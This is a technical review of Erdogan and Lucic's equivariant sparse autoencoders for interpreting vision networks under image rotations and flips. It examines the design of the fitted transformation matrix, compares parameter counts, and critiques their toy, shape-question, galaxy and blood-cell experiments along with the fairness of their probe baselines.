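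The canonical loss comes from work on models that generate images. In *Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations* (2024), Jin, Shrivastava and Fletcher train an autoencoder on pairs of images related by a known transformation. The model learns to encode the first image, transform the code and decode it into the second image, and to do the same in reverse. Part of the code changes with the transformation and the rest stays fixed, so an aeroplane can turn while the sky behind it stays still. In the equivariant SAE, the whole code should stay fixed, and M acts on the reconstructed activation.

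A rule such as M must fail when one image doesn't contain enough information to determine the next. In one of their examples, a handwritten digit rotates behind a stationary white square, so part of the digit disappears and reappears later. If the activation comes only from the visible image, no matrix can supply the missing part. Quarter turns of a whole square image avoid this problem because they rearrange the pixels without losing any.

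### Fitting M

M has its own training objective, which is to make Mᵖa₀ close to aₚ across many images and turns. M starts as the identity matrix, which is equivalent to assuming that rotation has no effect on the activations. If the layer is exactly invariant, the error is already zero and M does not change. Otherwise, training moves M away from the identity to reduce the error.

Starting M at the identity makes sense because M is then already correct for any part of the activation that rotation doesn't change. Nothing pulls M back towards the identity later, as a penalty would, but with enough examples this probably matters little. Erdogan and Lucic trained their first SAEs on 256-dimensional activations from 10,000 images. Each row of M has 256 unknown entries, and 10,000 pairs of activations provide 10,000 equations for them. This makes the overfitting that Lenc and Vedaldi found with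 ordinary least squares less likely.

Using powers of a single matrix guarantees that the rule for a half turn is the quarter-turn rule applied twice, whereas the blocks in a crosscoder can be unrelated. It also means that data from every turn helps to fit the same 65,536 matrix entries.

The powers can also prevent a good fit. For example, a unit's activation might be 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 as the image turns. If M acts on this unit alone, it is a single number m, and it predicts m, m² and m³ times the upright activation. The best fit is m = 0.94, which gives about 0.94, 0.88 and 0.83, whereas the actual activation returns to 1.0 after a half turn. If M can also use a neighbouring unit with the opposite pattern, swapping the two fits both exactly. M can therefore follow an irregularity that repeats across images, but only if the rest of the activation contains the information needed to predict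 it.

Nothing requires M⁴ to equal the identity, even though four quarter turns restore the image. In the original four-unit layer, let v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the activations at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Training on turns from the canonical image requires Mv₀ = v₁, M²v₀ = v₂ and M³v₀ = v₃. Because the four vectors are linearly independent, these conditions determine what M does to v₀, v₁ and v₂ but not what it does to v₃. M⁴v₀ equals Mv₃, so it could be any vector.

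Other images will usually determine where M sends v₃. If some canonical images contain left-facing edges, v₃ is also a starting activation, and M must map it to v₀ to fit the training pairs. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on this could add pairs that run from 270 degrees back to 0, or penalise ‖M⁴ − I‖².

D4 needs a second matrix, R, for the flip. Every member of D4 consists of at most one flip followed by up to three quarter turns, so the products MᵖRᑫ, with q equal to 0 or 1, cover all eight. Here too, the matrices may not follow the group's rules exactly. Two flips should cancel, so R² should be the identity. Flipping an image and then giving it a quarter turn is the same as giving it three quarter turns and then flipping it, so MR should equal RM³. If MR and RM³ differ, the tool's prediction for that image depends on which of the two sequences the designer chose.

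### Why the encoder has two layers

Most SAEs use a linear encoder, which computes a weighted sum for each latent and then sets most of the latents to zero. Erdogan and Lucic give the equivariant SAE's encoder two linear layers with a ReLU between them. The extra layer matters because a linear encoder can produce the same positive latent for different activations only if the differences between them don't change the weighted sum.

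In the original four-unit layer, invariance forces the four weights to be equal, so the latent depends only on the sum of the activations. Suppose an edge produces (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1) and a line produces (0.55, 0, 0.55, 0). Both sums are 1.1, so a linear encoder with invariant latents gives the edge and the line the same latent values.

A two-layer encoder can distinguish the edge from the line in every orientation. Suppose the first layer subtracts 0.6 from each unit's response and sets negative results to zero, and the second layer adds up what remains. The edge then gives 0.3 in every orientation, and the line gives 0. The first layer keeps only strong responses, and the second layer gives a positive output if any of the four places has one.

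However, an encoder can't give every feature its own set of hidden units in this way. For the shapes, galaxies and cells in the 2026 version, the encoder has 128 hidden units for 2,048 latents, so each hidden unit would have to serve many features. The symmetry simplifies the dictionary but makes encoding harder, because the encoder must recognise each feature in all its orientations.

### The number of weights

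Sharing one dictionary across orientations saves the most parameters in the decoder, but the encoder's size also affects the comparison somewhat. The parameter counts below again use 256-dimensional activations, 2,048 latents and C4, for which a plain SAE may need four times as many latents. They leave out biases and assume that both SAEs have encoders with 128 hidden units and that the crosscoder uses Gorton's linear encoder.

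| Tool | Encoder | Decoder | Matrix M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant SAE | 294,912 | 524,288 | 65,536 | 884,736 |
| SAE four times wider | 1,081,344 | 2,097,152 | – | 3,178,496 |
| Group crosscoder | 524,288 | 2,097,152 | – | 2,621,440 |

The equivariant SAE has 28 per cent as many weights as the wide SAE and 34 per cent as many as the crosscoder. Its two-layer encoder is smaller than a linear encoder would be, since the linear encoder's weight matrix alone would have 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 entries.

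With C latents, d-dimensional activations and a group of |G| transformations, sharing a dictionary removes (|G| − 1)dC decoder weights but adds d² weights for each matrix M. For C4 and 256 dimensions, this reduces the total when there are at least 86 latents, and nearly every practical dictionary has more.

### What the tool fits and what it fixes

The matrices are the adaptive part of the autoencoder. If a layer is invariant, M can stay at the identity. If the layer's units change places as the image turns, M can become a reordering, and it can also account for a unit that always responds weakly. Most of the other choices don't depend on the network.

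| Part of the tool | How it is set |
|---|---|
| Group and canonical images | The analyst chooses them |
| Entries of M and R | Training fits them to the network |
| One linear rule for all inputs | The design fixes it |
| Same latents across an orbit | The loss demands it, with a fixed weight |

The last row shows the most important limit on how far the tool adapts. The training methods of van der Ouderaa and colleagues and of Manolache and colleagues estimate how much asymmetry to allow. Erdogan and Lucic instead keep λ at 1, so the pressure towards equal latents is as strong for a network with hardly any symmetry as for a nearly equivariant one. No choice of M makes the tool a plain SAE, which can use different latents for different orientations.

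Suppose a network detects the handles of upright mugs but misses some handles when the mugs lie sideways. The canonical loss still trains the encoder to recover the upright activation, including the handle. If the network responds to the rim, and mugs with that kind of rim usually have handles, the encoder can learn to infer the handle from the rim. The "handle" latent will then be active for a sideways mug even though the network never represented its handle. If the sideways activation has no such clue, the encoder can only predict an average strength for the handle.

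M doesn't correct this, because M is the same for every mug and the failure affects only some of them. The failure appears only as a difference between the tool's prediction and the network's actual activation. An analyst who uses the latents to learn what the network detected should therefore inspect that difference in each orientation. The latents for a sideways image are best read as describing the upright activation.

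M can still show how individual features behave. Erdogan and Lucic suggest applying Mᵖ to the dictionary and checking which directions change. In the original four-unit layer, M leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so a feature with that direction is invariant. M changes (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1), so the edge feature depends on orientation. Equal latents don't show whether a feature is invariant, because the training objective requires them for both kinds of feature.

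The distance of M from the identity or from a textbook rule can depend on arbitrary choices of scale, which makes it an unreliable summary of the whole network. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's output by 7/9 and the next layer's weights on it by 9/7 changes M from a plain shift to the modified shift without changing what the network computes. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity which changes under such a rewriting is a property of the network's parameters, not of the function it computes.

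The eigenvalues of M don't have this problem. They are the factors by which M scales its characteristic patterns, and rewriting the activations as Ah changes M to AMA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. If M⁴ is the identity, every eigenvalue is 1, −1, i or −i. An eigenvalue of 1 belongs to a pattern that rotation leaves unchanged, and −1 to one that changes sign at each quarter turn. The eigenvalues i and −i belong to two patterns that turn into each other. Both the plain and the modified shift have each of these four eigenvalues once. An eigenvalue of size 0.95 means that M shrinks a pattern by 5 per cent at each turn, however one scales the units.

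### Supplying the orientation

The encoder takes only an activation as input, but applying Mᵖ requires knowing p. During training the analyst knows p because she rotates the images herself. For a new blood-cell image from a microscope, she doesn't know p, so she can compute the latents but can't predict the activation. She could try all four powers of M and keep the one with the smallest error. If an image looks the same after a half turn, this method can't distinguish 0 from 180 degrees, but the ambiguity does no harm because the two activations are identical.

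An earlier design, from *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations* (Winter, Bertolini and colleagues, 2022), estimates the transformation as part of the model. It combines an invariant code with a second network that predicts how to turn the decoder's output to match the input. For rotations in a plane, this network outputs a vector that turns with the image, and the vector's angle gives the rotation. Training also determines which orientation the decoder produces, so the canonical version can differ between training runs. The design reconstructs the data themselves, where the effect of a rotation is known, but a model that reconstructs hidden activations would also have to learn how a rotation changes them.

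In the equivariant SAE, the analyst chooses the canonical version of each image. If she chose the sideways version every time instead of the upright one, the same latents would work with MD in place of D, provided the rule holds exactly. Choosing inconsistently is a bigger problem. Suppose a dataset contains an image of an upward arrow and an otherwise identical image of a rightward arrow, and she treats both as canonical. Turning the first image produces the second, so the encoder receives the same activation, (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), with two different targets. The canonical loss is lowest at the average of the two targets, (0.5, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05), which describes neither arrow.

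Exact duplicates like these are rare in photographs. But datasets of cells or galaxies contain similar objects at every angle, so the encoder may have to use minor details to identify which version the analyst stored as canonical.

### From adaptive to equivariant

The 2025 version presents "adaptive" SAEs as tools that adjust to a model's own level of equivariance. It covers quarter turns of artificial images of simple shapes. Its equivariant SAEs have two-layer encoders with 512 hidden units, while the ordinary SAEs have linear encoders, so a difference in their results could come from the extra layer as well as from the symmetry.

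In the 2026 version, Erdogan and Lucic give every SAE a two-layer encoder, which removes that difference. They compare the three losses, add D4 and extend the tests to galaxies, blood cells and a toy model with known features. They also rename the tools "Equivariant SAEs" and now justify them as a way to build the data's symmetries into an SAE's assumptions. The new name fits the latents better, since training makes them invariant regardless of the network. But this justification is weaker for an analysis tool, because a network trained on symmetric data may not have learned the symmetry.

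## Do adaptively equivariant sparse autoencoders find better features?

In the 2026 version of their paper, Erdogan and Lucic report that equivariant SAEs find more useful features than ordinary SAEs but reconstruct activations less accurately. Their four experiments are fairly good evidence that training an SAE to ignore orientation helps with questions whose answers don't depend on orientation. The evidence for the adaptive part of the design, the fitted matrix M, is much weaker.

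Each experiment compares the three equivariant versions with ordinary TopK SAEs, Gorton's group crosscoders and archetypal SAEs, whose dictionary directions must be weighted averages of real activations. The ordinary and archetypal SAEs each have a narrow version, with as many latents as the equivariant SAE, and a wide version, with four times as many. Erdogan and Lucic trained all the SAEs on both canonical and transformed inputs and averaged the main results over three training runs.

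### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Erdogan and Lucic first made artificial activations from features they chose. Each activation is a vector of 16 numbers, the sum of the directions of the features present. With N features, each is present with probability 1/N, so an activation contains one feature on average. A fixed matrix rotates every activation, and applying it four times restores the original. They used 8, 16, 18 and 32 features. With more than 16, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

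They scored each SAE on reconstruction error, feature recovery and feature detection. For feature recovery, they paired dictionary directions with true features to maximize the average cosine similarity. For feature detection, they trained a classifier to predict, from one or four latents, whether a given feature was present. The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately but did better on recovery and detection as the number of features and the interference grew. The pattern was similar when the orbit had 8, 16 or 32 members instead of four.

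Some of the advantage in recovery and detection comes from how the scores work. Recovery compares the dictionary with the canonical version of each feature, so a narrow ordinary SAE that stores a feature in a different orientation scores badly. Detection from one latent has a similar bias. Suppose an ordinary SAE has a perfect latent for each of a feature's four orientations. A classifier that uses only one of them finds the feature a quarter of the time and never gives a false alarm, so its F1 score is 0.4, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses all four. The wide SAEs and the four-latent scores therefore give the fairer comparison.

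Erdogan and Lucic also tested whether the choice of canonical version matters by picking it at random in each of five runs. The equivariant SAEs' average F1 from four latents was between 0.85 and 0.93 with 8 features, and between 0.51 and 0.63 with 32. The latent loss, which directly penalises differences between the codes for different orientations, gave the best detection in seven of eight comparisons. Erdogan and Lucic call the drop from their main results slight and attribute it to canonical features being less perpendicular when they come from different orientations.

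The toy model satisfies the extended linear representation hypothesis by construction. One matrix turns every feature exactly, and the strengths never change. The experiment therefore shows that an equivariant SAE has an advantage when its assumptions are true, but it does not test how closely real networks meet them.

### How well does one matrix predict the change?

The answer depends partly on how well M fits the activations of trained networks. Erdogan and Lucic measured this fit with R², the share of the variance in the transformed images' activations that a prediction explains. They compared M with the identity matrix, which predicts no change.

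| Network | R² with the identity | R² with fitted M | Share of the identity's error that M removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN autoencoder, simple shapes, C4 | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT), simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the transformer, the identity leaves 0.050 of the variance unexplained and M leaves 0.019, so M removes 62 per cent of the error.

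M explained more than 97 per cent of the variance in the three networks that processed simple shapes, which are the two in the table and a fully connected autoencoder (MLP). Erdogan and Lucic attribute this variance to rotating the input, but most of the transformer's variance comes from differences between images, which the identity already predicts. M accounts for less than two thirds of what the identity misses in the transformer, and about half in DinoBloom. One matrix per turn therefore describes the CNN's response to rotation very well, but DinoBloom's only roughly.

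When the two R² values are close, adapting gains little. Assuming that the transformer is invariant lowers R² by only three percentage points compared with fitting M, but the same assumption would be badly wrong for the CNN. We can't tell from the gap whether the changes matter, however, since a feature that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance can still determine the network's answer. The figure of 0.950 may also overstate the transformer's invariance. If the variance is measured around a single average for all units, permanent differences between units count as variance that the identity explains.

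The CNN is also a favourable case for M. It is an autoencoder that compresses each image into 256 numbers and then redraws it, so it has to record which way the image faces. Erdogan and Lucic trained it on randomly transformed images and took its activations before the ReLU step, which would have set negative values to zero. The transformer had been trained on ordinary photographs, and they did not train it further.

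### 180 questions about shapes

The second experiment tests whether the features help answer questions about an image. Each image is 64 pixels wide and has one of eight shapes in each of its four quadrants. Every shape looks different after a quarter turn, but the rectangle and the diagonal line look the same after a half turn.

Erdogan and Lucic wrote 180 yes-or-no questions. Eight ask whether a given shape is anywhere in the image, 28 whether it appears in a given orientation, 32 whether it is in a given quadrant, and 112 whether it appears in a given orientation and quadrant. Rotating the image turns the shapes and moves them between quadrants, so it can change the answer to any question except the first eight.

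For each question, they kept only the latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" images. They decoded these latents into an activation, applied M for the equivariant SAEs, and trained a probe on the result. The probe was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

The table gives F1 scores for SAEs with K = 8, averaged over the three base networks. In each cell, the first number is for the best ordinary or archetypal SAE and the second is for the best equivariant one.

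| Question | Group | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape present | C4 | 0.357 / 0.465 | 0.664 / 0.752 | 0.829 / 0.872 |
| Shape present | D4 | 0.395 / 0.489 | 0.692 / 0.762 | 0.849 / 0.861 |
| Orientation | C4 | 0.094 / 0.465 | 0.551 / 0.768 | 0.806 / 0.891 |
| Orientation | D4 | 0.058 / 0.475 | 0.376 / 0.740 | 0.553 / 0.836 |
| Quadrant | C4 | 0.022 / 0.112 | 0.289 / 0.430 | 0.629 / 0.665 |
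| Quadrant | D4 | 0.040 / 0.136 | 0.297 / 0.395 | 0.639 / 0.599 |

The equivariant SAEs have their largest advantage on orientation, especially under D4. On orientation and on whether a shape is present, the gap shrinks steadily as the number of latents grows. On quadrants it shrinks only between four and 16 latents. The gap should shrink if ordinary SAEs spread a shape over several latents, because a limit on latents then hurts them more. In the last cell, a wide ordinary SAE scores 0.639 and the best equivariant version scores 0.599, even though the wide SAE has only four times as many latents and D4 has eight transformations. Both scores have a reported uncertainty of about 0.017, so the lead could be partly luck.

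The scores for one latent are low in absolute terms. A probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.59 on whether a shape is present, because about 41 per cent of images contain any given shape, and 0.22 on quadrants. All the one-latent scores for these two kinds of question are below those levels. Scores this low make a ratio such as 0.112 to 0.022 unimpressive, but they don't show that the latents are useless, because a trained probe often answers "no" when it is unsure, which lowers F1.

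In the 2025 version, the equivariant SAEs already gave the best probes on reconstructions for every kind of question, and they have kept their advantage now that every SAE has a two-layer encoder. But that encoder has only 128 hidden units, so an ordinary SAE must now compress an autoencoder's 256 numbers to 128 before computing its latents. The usual linear encoder has no such bottleneck. The bottleneck may hurt ordinary SAEs more, because they have to represent orientation and the equivariant ones don't. Testing the ordinary SAEs with both kinds of encoder would show whether it does.

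### The probe receives the rotation

The orientation results have a more serious problem. An equivariant SAE's latents should be the same in every orientation, so they can't record how far an image has turned. The probe gets this information from Mᵖ, where p is the number of quarter turns the researchers applied. Under D4, it gets the number of flips in the same way. Erdogan and Lucic define the transformed reconstruction by this formula and state that they train the probes on that reconstruction. The ordinary SAEs don't receive p and have to encode the orientation in their latents.

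The probe can identify the rotation even when the latents contain no information about the image. In the extreme case, no latent is active and the decoder outputs only its constant offset b. After zero to three turns, the transformed outputs are b, Mb, M²b and M³b. Unless M leaves b unchanged, some of these vectors differ, and each is the same for every image. Decision trees can separate them even when the differences are tiny.

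Knowing the rotation may help a lot on these questions. The canonical images appear to show every shape in its standard orientation. If so, the answer to "is there a sideways C?" is "yes" exactly when the image contains a C and has been rotated by the matching amount. A probe given only p could answer "yes" whenever the rotation matched. It would miss no true case, and 41 per cent of its "yes" answers would be right. Its F1 would be 0.59, higher than any SAE in the table scores with one latent.

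The other orientation scores fit this explanation. With 16 latents under C4, the best equivariant SAE scores about as well on orientation (0.891) as on whether the shape is present (0.872). Under D4, the two scores are 0.836 and 0.861. The best ordinary SAE scores 0.849 on presence but only 0.553 on orientation. In the 2025 version, probes that received only the latents also did worse on questions that depend on orientation, as Erdogan and Lucic had expected from a code trained to be invariant.

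M is part of the tool, and an analyst who rotates an image herself knows p, but for a fair comparison every probe should receive p. Adding it to the input of the ordinary SAEs' probes would be easy and would probably remove some of the gap. The researchers could also compare the equivariant SAE's probes with probes trained on the network's own activations. If probes predicted orientation better from the reconstructions than from the original activations, p would be the likely reason.

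The eight questions about whether a shape is present avoid the problem because their answers don't depend on p. On these questions, the best equivariant SAE leads by 0.088 under C4 and 0.070 under D4 when the probe can use four latents. With 16 latents, the leads are 0.043 and 0.012, and the D4 lead is smaller than the uncertainty of either score. Equivariant SAEs therefore seem to describe the shapes more compactly, as they are designed to, but they have at most a small advantage when the probe can use many latents.

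### Galaxies and blood cells

The other two experiments use networks that scientists might want to interpret. GalaxyMNIST contains images of galaxies in four classes. The network is a ConvNeXT, a modern convolutional design, trained on a million galaxy images and then on another 170,000. Erdogan and Lucic trained their SAEs on a middle layer and treated the 256 values at each position on its grid as a separate activation. MLL23 contains images of white blood cells and related cells in 18 classes. The network is DinoBloom, a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 images of single blood cells, and the SAEs are trained on the one vector that summarises the whole image.

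The probes were logistic regressions that predicted the class. Erdogan and Lucic report that the equivariant SAEs again gave more useful features and worse reconstructions.

Both sets of labels are invariant to rotation, since a cell keeps its type when someone turns the slide. Training an equivariant SAE pushes its encoder to discard whatever changes with rotation, so these labels favour it largely regardless of how well it describes the network. An ordinary SAE may use a different latent for each of four orientations. With 100 labelled examples of a cell type, its probe would then have to learn four weights from about 25 examples each, while an equivariant SAE's probe could learn one weight from all 100.

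Invariance can help in this way without a new dictionary. *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* studied networks with built-in equivariance and found that analysing invariant versions of their internal codes worked better than analysing the codes directly. In its image classification case, even random invariant projections kept much of the information. A useful control for the galaxies and cells would be to run each image through an ordinary SAE in all four orientations and average the latents before training the probe. If the averaged latents did as well as the equivariant ones, the benefit would come from invariance alone. The equivariant SAE would still take less compute to use, because it needs one run of the network per image instead of four.

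These labels also can't show whether M restores the orientation correctly, because they don't change when the image turns. Testing this on real images would require a property that turns with the image, such as the direction of a galaxy's long axis.

Cells and galaxies also have no upright position to use as the canonical one. The toy experiment with random canonical versions only partly addresses this, because it seems to fix one version of each feature for a whole run, whereas the angle of a structure can vary from one canonical cell image to the next.

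### Why might worse reconstructions give better probes?

Researchers usually judge an SAE partly by how well it reconstructs activations, so it is odd that adaptively equivariant SAEs have more useful features despite reconstructing less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic propose that ordinary SAEs "cheat" by learning directions that match no true feature but help reconstruct many unrelated inputs. The toy model supports this explanation. Its true features can be compared with the dictionary, and ordinary SAEs match them less well in the harder cases.

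The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* also argues that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs as tools for finding concepts, because each design can recover only some kinds of concept, as Hindupur and colleagues found. The equivariant SAE has this limitation too, and will tend to miss any feature whose strength changes with orientation.

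The equivariant SAE may therefore reconstruct badly because it leaves out part of what the network computes. In DinoBloom, M leaves about 12 per cent of the variance unexplained even when given the network's true canonical activation. A better dictionary could hardly recover this variance, while an ordinary SAE has no such limit. The missing part could include cases where the network handles a sideways cell differently from an upright one. A probe for cell type would not reveal the loss, since features that omit the network's irregularities can still contain enough information to identify the cell type.

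Reconstruction error and probe accuracy can rank two tools differently even when neither tool is flawed. Suppose that 90 per cent of the variance in a layer comes from brightness and 10 per cent from cell type. A tool that keeps only brightness has a reconstruction error of 10 per cent, but a probe on its output can only guess the cell type. A tool that keeps only cell type has an error of 90 per cent, but a probe on its output can identify the cell type perfectly. The second tool is better for classifying cells, but neither describes the layer completely.

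Both explanations could be partly right. The researchers could tell them apart by putting the reconstructed activations back into the network, because the later layers of the two autoencoders turn the 256 numbers into a picture. The redrawn shapes would look right if the equivariant SAE had discarded only unimportant variation. Otherwise, errors in the picture should show what information the network uses that the SAE discarded.

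The gap in the toy model may have a simpler explanation. In the runs with random canonical versions, the equivariant SAEs' mean squared error stayed between 0.093 and 0.098, whether there were 8 features or 32. Each activation contains one feature of length 1 on average, so its average squared length is about 1, or 0.0625 for each of the 16 dimensions. If the reported error is an average over dimensions, always outputting zero would have given a lower error than the equivariant SAEs did. This is hard to reconcile with their dictionary directions, which have an average cosine of about 0.8 with the true features.

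The numbers make sense if the comparison leaves out M. Suppose an SAE recovers every canonical activation perfectly, but we compare its output with the input activation, which may have been turned. A quarter of the inputs have not been turned and match exactly. The others are roughly perpendicular to their canonical versions, so the squared distance is about 2. The average over all four orientations is 1.5, or 0.094 per dimension, almost exactly the reported error. Erdogan and Lucic define the error as the difference between inputs and reconstructions, but don't specify whether M is applied first.

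If the paper left M out, the gap in the toy model is not evidence of lost information, because the output of a tool designed to return upright activations has to differ from sideways ones. If the reported error is instead a total over the 16 dimensions, it is about a tenth of the squared length, and this explanation fails. It would then be surprising that having four times as many features did not make reconstruction harder.

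### How far can one trust probe scores?

Erdogan and Lucic justify their use of probes by citing *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which examines SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. To measure noise, Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. The most reliable of the general quality tests was sae-probes, which trains probes on a few latents for 113 datasets. With five latents, two SAEs must differ in accuracy by about 0.008 for a single comparison to be trustworthy. For an older probing test with five datasets and one latent, the threshold is 0.035. Another test measures whether removing the latents tied to one class leaves other classes unharmed. In one setting, its threshold was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

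Even the best test did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence. Four of these seven measured reconstruction, and two were sae-probes with one and five latents. With 16 latents, a different variant scored best on sae-probes for each of the three training seeds.

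These thresholds come from accuracy scores on language models, so they don't apply directly to F1 scores for shapes, but they are still a rough guide to which of Erdogan and Lucic's comparisons to take seriously. A lead of 0.088 on whether a shape is present is probably real. The three equivariant losses score too closely to show which is best. With 16 latents, for example, they score 0.869, 0.868 and 0.872 on the same kind of question. Chanin also argues that sae-probes is reliable partly because it has many datasets. But the 180 questions about shapes all concern the same eight shapes and the same kind of image, and the galaxies and cells provide only one dataset each.

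Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other measure Chanin examined. That doesn't make it a valid measure of feature quality, because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods that work directly on a language model's activations. For each of 113 tasks, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes included. They picked SAE probes for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes were no more helpful when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

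Erdogan and Lucic select latents in a similar way, and they accept that probes on the original activations often do better than probes on SAEs. They claim only that equivariant SAEs are more useful than other SAEs. This gives someone who just wants to classify blood cells little reason to use one. The claim matters more to an analyst who wants to know which features the network represents, though probe accuracy is indirect evidence of that.

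Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs looked promising for several uses, such as detecting mislabelled data, but they got similar results without SAEs after improving the baselines. Giving p to every probe and averaging ordinary latents over rotations would be similar improvements to the baselines.

Average scores can also hide problems with the features an SAE uses most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of language-model SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. The toy model can't reveal this problem because all its features are equally common.

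M makes it easy to find one kind of redundancy in an equivariant SAE. If MᵖDᵢ nearly equals Dⱼ for two different dictionary entries, the SAE has stored a rotated copy of a feature, which its design should make unnecessary. Counting such pairs would test the main promise of the method without a probe.

### What does the fitted matrix contribute?

Erdogan and Lucic train M separately from the SAE, so replacing M with the identity, a textbook rotation or random numbers would not change the dictionary or the latents. M therefore has no effect on the recovery and detection scores in the toy model, or on any probe that uses only latents. It can affect a probe only through the transformed reconstructions, which also give the probe the applied rotation, p, so the experiments can't separate the effect of M's match to the network from the benefit of receiving p.

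None of the four experiments compares a free M with one that obeys the group's rules exactly. The only fixed alternative they test is the identity, and only for predicting activations. An informative comparison would include a matrix forced to satisfy M⁴ = I, and perhaps one that must also preserve lengths. If the constrained matrices predicted held-out activations as well as the free one, the freedom would be unnecessary for that network. All versions should receive the same p, which would also avoid the problem with the orientation questions.

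Erdogan and Lucic also did not vary a network's equivariance on purpose. Their five networks range from nearly invariant to strongly dependent on orientation, but they also differ in architecture, training data and task, and three of them process different images from the other two. The detailed scores for the shapes are averages over three networks, even though the identity explains 18 per cent of the variance in one and 95 per cent in another. One could test whether a tool adapts by training the same CNN several times, with rotated copies making up none, a quarter, half or all of its training images, and then fitting an SAE and a matrix to each.

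No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results as of October 2026. Erdogan and Lucic have released their code, and each of their experiments ran on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, so other researchers could run most of the missing controls with little computing power.
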